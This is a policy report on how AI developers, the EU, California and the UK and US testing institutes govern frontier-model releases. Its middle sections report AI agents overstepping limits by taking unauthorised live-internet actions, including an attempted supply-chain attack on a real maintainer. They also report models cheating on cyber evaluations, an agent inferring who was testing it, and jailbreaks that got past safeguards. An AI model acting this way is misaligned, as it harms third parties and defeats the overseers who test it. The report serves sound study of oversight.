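The unreasonable-risk test would have been hard to apply, because nobody can estimate these risks well and a developer would have learned what "unreasonable" meant only after a lawsuit. But dropping the test removed the only provision in either state that would have let a court judge a release by a standard the developer had not written.

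### OpenAI's translation of its policy into legal terms

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, but the two frameworks cover different dangers.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
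|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | Covered |
| Autonomy | AI self-improvement | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Covered |

The four dangers in the Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the Code requires companies to address. OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in a document written for regulators thirteen months after dropping persuasion from its own policy. The EU therefore widened the range of dangers that OpenAI formally addresses, which voluntary commitments had not done.

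The two documents also cover different scales of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching the scale of harm that OpenAI's main policy is designed to prevent.

Having two documents lets a company separate what the law requires from what it has chosen to do. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only there than one in the framework OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, although the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic similarly addresses the legal definitions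 of catastrophe outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Three months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, a category that neither the EU nor California defines.

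## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

European and American law leaves the first judgement about a model to its developer. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models, often before release. Both measure what models can do and how well their safeguards work, but neither can stop a release. The US Commerce Department did interrupt one in June 2026, when it used export-control law against two Anthropic models.

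### How the institutes test a model

Developers give the institutes access voluntarily. Leading companies agreed to government testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and by spring 2024 AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the older ones, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

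CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). AISI covers these too, and tests whether models would sabotage safety research, copy themselves or escape from a sealed test environment.

To measure a model's full ability, testers need a version that does not refuse, so developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the protected version and, ideally, inside knowledge of how it works. The clearest published case of a government test changing a safeguard is in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a repost of OpenAI's own account. According to that account, AISI began attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. AISI and OpenAI met about weekly, and OpenAI supplied special configurations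 and non-public resources that helped AISI find failures an outside attacker would struggle to reproduce. In separate American tests, an attack on OpenAI's systems worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

No rule guarantees testers a minimum amount of time with a model. Some outside evaluators get no access before a release, others get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 business days. AISI showed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a rushed or low-budget test can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

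The developer and government officials see the results first. CAISI can test in classified settings and share its work with a task force of specialists from across the government. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, so the public may never learn what it found. Companies still decide whether to deploy their models, and the UK government says that AISI's findings help them make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

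### New names in 2025

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain replaced the word with "security" on 14 February and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, and CAISI now also uses its agreements to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition".

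The institutes had never had power over releases, and their new, narrower missions did not change that. They kept testing for the dangers that company frameworks cover, and more developers began working with them. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026.

### The first joint tests

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They compared each with earlier models on biology, hacking and software tasks. According to the joint report on o1, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35%. The American team got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

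The institutes published these results on 19 November and 18 December, after both models were on sale. Neither company announced a delay or a new restriction in response. This was defensible at the time because the models could do little that a competent attacker would need. But the Sonnet result shows how little protection refusals gave, six months before Anthropic first had to rely on safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

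### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 the results were much more alarming. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that the institute could test whether the model was a sharp advance in hacking ability, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with its predecessors.

It used two methods. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, which tests individual skills. In a cyber range, it must work its way through a simulated network, which tests whether it can combine those skills into a complete attack. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can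 autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first range could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

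The simulated networks had no security staff or monitoring, so the tests did not show that Mythos Preview could defeat an organisation that was watching for intruders, though many organisations are not. Google had removed its separate threshold for attacks on poorly protected organisations in September 2025. Seven months later, AISI found a model that could carry out something close to such an attack from start to finish.

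It is hard to tell whether AISI's work affected access to the model. Anthropic had already decided on a limited release when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came out afterwards. AISI may have shared its findings privately before then. Its published test let outsiders check the claim that the model was too dangerous for general release, which critics might otherwise have dismissed as marketing.

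### An incident in the institute's own tests

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges using AI agents built on models including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. In 19 instances, the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

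In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. According to the technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the model opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

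Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the findings on 4 August. Ten days later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and cited incidents in cybersecurity tests, though by then it had also disclosed several incidents of its own. AISI tightened the security of its tests and acknowledged that it had more work to do. Government testers need the same models without safeguards that company testers use, so they face the same containment problem that OpenAI had with Hugging Face that month.

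### GPT-6 Astra after its release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and cited its own honeypot tests as evidence that the model would respect security boundaries. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Both findings can be correct. OpenAI's honeypots tested for attacks on the surrounding test systems, while AISI looked for attacks that go through other people's software. A model can learn to avoid the first kind of attack and still attempt the second. AISI's result is more useful for judging how far Astra's good behaviour extends, because the developer did not design the test.

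AISI's supply-chain finding had no visible effect on Astra's release. OpenAI revised the model's system card on 29 September, the day after AISI published, but only to add an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. The change log up to that date does not mention the finding. OpenAI had delayed Astra in August because of its own evaluations and did not cite a government test in explaining the delay.

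### What the evidence showed when companies changed their rules

AISI's trend reports help test the claim that company rules followed evidence about capabilities. The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of evaluations. The report found that models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around half by the time it was published. According to the UK government, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on how quickly frontier AI was advancing.

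Two months later, Anthropic removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy without explanation, and nothing in AISI's results supported the change. If Anthropic thought hacking was too unlikely to cause a catastrophe, public evidence increasingly contradicted that view, and Mythos Preview followed within weeks. OpenAI's decisions fit the trend better, since it first treated a model as High for cyberattacks that same February.

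In the spring of 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, that the doubling time was shrinking, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier projections.

The evidence on safeguards was more favorable to the companies. In April 2024, AISI found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the models it tested. By the time of the trends report, its experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, roughly 40 times as long as the minutes they had needed for an earlier model. That supports a rule that allows the release of a dangerous model with strong safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

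AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. On 17 February 2026, a week before Anthropic's rewrite took effect, the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a good measure of safety only while attackers have to do the work by hand.

AISI also measured how soon dangerous abilities become available to everyone. In July 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

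A company can reasonably argue from marginal risk that holding a model back for a year will achieve little if anyone can download its equal by then. For the first few months, though, the leading model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, and defenders can use a delay to fix the flaws the model finds. A short gap between leading and downloadable models therefore makes a brief restriction more sensible than a long one.

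All these measurements have become harder to trust. AISI found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. In April 2026 it placed an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history. A model that can work out who is testing it could behave differently during the test.

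### Measurement without a limit

Neither institute appears to have published an acceptable level of risk. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify systems as safe. AISI describes its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of frontier AI. CAISI's agreements are meant to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements to products.

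AISI has come closest through its work on safety cases. It published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities in November 2024, principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, and an example of a full argument about misuse in May 2025. These documents help a developer structure its case, but they don't specify how much risk may remain. In the earlier cyberattack example, an institute could establish that attackers succeed 3% of the time with the unguarded model and 1.2% with the guarded one, but somebody else would have to decide whether $4 million of added harm a year is tolerable.

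Developers give the institutes unreleased models and details of their safeguards because the institutes cannot use them to block a product. An institute with a veto might get less cooperation unless the law also compelled access. This arrangement also lets a company cite a government test to impress customers without having met any government standard.

### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

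On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that involved the government more closely in decisions about releasing AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

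Developers can offer the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

This is a capability threshold like those in company frameworks, but the government sets it and outsiders cannot read it. Crossing it does not oblige the developer to do anything. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing them.

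### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another route.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
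| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, it shut out Americans as well.

Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They were its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Both were unusual. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.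 Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account. The method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

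This marginal-risk argument is persuasive for those particular outputs, because blocking Fable 5 would not have kept them from anyone. But officials could reasonably have worried about what else the method might unlock, since the underlying model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic answers that it had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass got past only this margin. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

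Anthropic also complained that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). If the standard was that no jailbreak may exist, this is right, because AISI's record suggests that no current model would pass.

Nobody outside the government knows whether that was the standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that Commerce had not published the order or its reasons, or explained what Anthropic had to do to comply. The secrecy encouraged suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier that year. A senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

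To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what risk justified keeping the model off the market for more than two weeks. Lutnick, rather than CAISI, made the decision.

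In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted organisations, according to Tech Policy Press. When the controls ended, he described the department's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). These two statements are the closest the US government has come to ruling a frontier model safe enough to deploy, and it published no criterion with either.

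The episode changed safeguards, timing and access at once, which none of the institutes' published tests had visibly done. It also affected other companies. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step. Cooperation was still legally voluntary, but two weeks earlier the government had shown that it could act against a company whose release it disliked.

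Anthropic responded by asking for clearer rules. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. A shared scale would help officials distinguish a minor bypass from an emergency. The first criterion again measures danger against what other models can already do, so a jailbreak's rating would fall as competitors' models improve.

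### Proposals for a government veto

Anthropic's chief executive went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

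David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that a leading company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. The objection has some merit against audits and embedded evaluators, which cost small companies proportionally more and which Anthropic has already begun to adopt. It is weaker against the speed limits because they would restrict the companies with the strongest models first, and Anthropic had just told investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research.

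Congress has moved in the same direction. In June a bipartisan draft would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By early December there were three stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

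| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

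None of these proposals is law. The MONITOR Act would change the most because it would require developers to get the government's agreement in advance, which neither the EU nor any American state requires. A regulator with that power would have to decide how much residual risk to accept, which both testing institutes have left to others. Without a published answer, companies could face more decisions like the one in June.

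Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the gap AISI measured in July between closed and downloadable models holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking abilities of today's best closed models within nine months.

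## How far the frameworks agree: comparisons across companies

Developers still set their own thresholds, so whether a model counts as safe enough can depend on who built it. Researchers have compared the frameworks by listing their parts, grading them against one standard and converting their thresholds into a common unit. The frameworks agree much more on which dangers to cover and which steps to prescribe than on the decision a given model would get.

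### What the frameworks contain

For its December 2025 catalogue, METR collected passages from twelve policies and recorded which of nine elements each policy contained.

| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
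| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cohere's policy was unusual because it dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code.

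A count like this doesn't distinguish loose promises from firm ones. METR counted Google as having a condition for halting development, although Google could continue as long as it considered the weights secure enough. Some of the promises have also changed since. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Meta has replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations".

### How the frameworks scored

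Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management group SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies' commitments on how specific and firm they were. They used 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

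Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

| Area | Best company | Median | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
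| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

The last column suggests that governance and risk analysis fall short for different reasons. Good governance practices already exist in the industry, but most companies have not adopted them. METR found accountability measures in all twelve policies, yet seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Risk analysis is harder to fix by copying, because even a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would score only 39%.

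Three gaps stand out:

- **Unknown dangers.** Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for risks outside their existing categories, and none scored above 10%.
- **Tolerable risk.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None stated a limit that combined the probability of harm with its severity.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

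The second gap matters most for release decisions, because a company that has not said how much risk it accepts cannot show that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below that level.

The scores depend on judgement. No company got more than 10% for setting a numerical standard for its deployment safeguards, although xAI's framework at the time required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which looks like such a standard, if a narrow one. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google, while the AI Lab Watch blog, which also considered what companies did outside their frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. A company's written commitments can also be better or worse than its actual practice.

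### The thresholds now in force

The table summarises the cyber and biological thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lower level | None | **High:** automates complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | None |
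| Cyber, upper level | None | **Critical:** develops zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | **Critical level:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon | **High:** meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | **Tracked level:** like the critical level, but for "significant" harm |
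| Biology, upper level | Replaces scarce specialists in designing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, compared with the best AI models of 2023 | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a regulated or new one without human help | **Critical level:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

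The levels in each row are only roughly equivalent. For example, Google's critical level for biology concerns less capable attackers than the other companies' upper thresholds do, and is closer to their lower thresholds.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that cyber thresholds often leave unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's High level is unclear in this way, which can change the result, since an expert may get a model to do things that a novice cannot.

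### One ability under three rules

A model that can find useful software flaws and exploit them without human help would count as High under OpenAI's framework, and the company would have to sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Google would also have to ask how much extra harm attackers could do with the model, so it might stay below Google's critical level. Anthropic's policy sets no cyber threshold.

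Anterola and colleagues found a real example in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI treated the model as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts in its later test, so it would also have been High under OpenAI's definition, but it crossed no cyber threshold at Anthropic.

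Anthropic still chose not to release Mythos Preview to the general public, so a difference between two frameworks does not always lead to the expected difference in conduct.

The evidence of agreement on substance is better in biology. Bengio and colleagues reported that all three companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI also word their lower thresholds similarly.

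Even companies with similar thresholds may well reach different decisions, because the thresholds can be hard to apply and open to more than one reading. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it was difficult to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that "many models already" met its upper threshold if the wording was taken literally, but said that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. It changed the wording the next month.

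Published results don't show how often this happens, because each company mostly tests its own models in its own way. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger even a biological alert in November 2025, although OpenAI had put GPT-5 in its High category that August. Gemini may have been less dangerous, or Google's test may have been less sensitive. Someone would have to put the same model through both companies' full procedures to tell these explanations apart.

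### Turning cyber thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing cyber thresholds by the annual harm they would allow. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the success rate and the cost of each successful attack, as in the earlier cyberattack example, then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. They chose many of the parameters themselves to illustrate the method and warn against using the results for release decisions.

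Their model divides an estimated $500 billion of annual cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware and similar takeovers of large companies' networks. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The annual harm is $100 billion.
2. Public access to the model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000.
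3. These succeed 60% of the time, a rate taken from the model's six successes in ten on the simulated network. That makes 3,000 additional successes.
4. At $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

The release multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access. It is 2 for open weights and much lower for trusted access.

| Form of release | Multiplier for this attack | Added harm from this attack | Added harm from all ten kinds |
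|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| Internal use | About 0 | About 0 | Under $10 million |

Anterola and colleagues use a reference level of $1 billion a year, taken from California's SB 53. The match is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident. To bring the total below this level, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Trusted access would achieve this in their model, but the result depends on vetting excluding attackers as well as they assume. No published measurements support the multipliers they use for trusted access.

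The total is also very sensitive to other choices. In the ransomware calculation, only the new attempts benefit from the AI model. If the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The 60% figure, however, comes from a network with no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. With that figure, the added harm would be about $1.7 billion. They don't resolve the sevenfold gap between the two rates or count any benefit to defenders from using AI themselves.

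A bigger problem for setting a threshold is that the total hardly depends on whether a model can complete the simulated attack. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the $1 billion reference level. Treating that level as a strict limit would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker models too.

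Anterola and colleagues propose, as a minimum threshold, that every company strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They do not derive this threshold from the dollar total, partly because the total's inputs are so uncertain. Companies could set stricter thresholds. The test would fix the amount of computation in advance, at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), because models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

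The number of attempts also matters. Anterola and colleagues want a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky attempt. But with the method they choose, a single success always puts the bound above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. One complete takeover is still meaningful evidence, but companies would need to make the same number of attempts for their results to be comparable.

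This minimum would have been less cautious than OpenAI's practice, since OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High in February 2026 even though the model failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack. The proposal would have made the most difference at Anthropic, because Mythos Preview would have triggered a requirement absent from Anthropic's policy.

### Why biology has no common minimum yet

The same formula works in principle for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. An attacker has to complete several stages, from planning to delivery, and the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and all the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the overall probability is one in 20,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double that, to one in 10,000.

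Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the main obstacle, and models already do very well on some of these tests. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps there. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation could make those stages easier, so their difficulty is not a permanent safeguard. A low estimate for one route would not rule out success by another.

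Incident reports can correct a bad estimate about cybercrime, but there is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks, so Anterola and colleagues could not check any of the three terms in the formula against experience. They found no test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and that several organisations have validated.

Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but no outsider can replicate them. Uplift on laboratory protocols rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the rise and fall could both be due to chance, and a model that detected the trial might also have given less help than it could.

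Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future minimum. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. Stronger safeguards would apply if the model could plausibly double an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the stages that now stop most attackers. Nobody has produced those estimates, so for now the companies' frameworks have only similar wording in common.

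### Whether the rules should match

The argument for keeping different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. In a framework quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is "nascent and evolving". A common rule written too early could make every company rely on the same bad test. For example, leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

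Different frameworks also let companies learn from one another. On 16 of Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria, a company outside the five they consider frontier leaders scored highest. G42, for instance, had the only formal management committee for AI risk that scored well. Once one company has adopted a practice, others can't dismiss it as impossible so easily. However, smaller developers may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less dangerous.

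In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative model, giving only vetted users access to a Mythos-level system adds $320 million of harm a year, while giving the public access adds $67.9 billion. But attackers can choose whichever system has the weakest protection. If four companies vetted their users and a fifth did not, attackers would use the fifth company's system, and the other four would have prevented little harm. The fifth company would also gain customers, which would put pressure on the others to relax their rules.

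Anthropic's reason for not binding itself alone is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. The same reason supports a common minimum for all developers. Anthropic also recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

There is a strong case for companies using different test methods and safeguards, because they can compare the results. The case for differing on whether a danger has a threshold at all is much weaker, because a company learns little about cyber thresholds by not having one. A common minimum would leave room for experiments and stricter rules. There is enough evidence to try one for cyberattacks, provided that regulators replace the test when it stops being informative. Biology would first need a shared testing method.

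A minimum that only the leading American companies adopted would still leave a large gap. If the lag the UK institute measured in July held, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview's April hacking abilities by about November.
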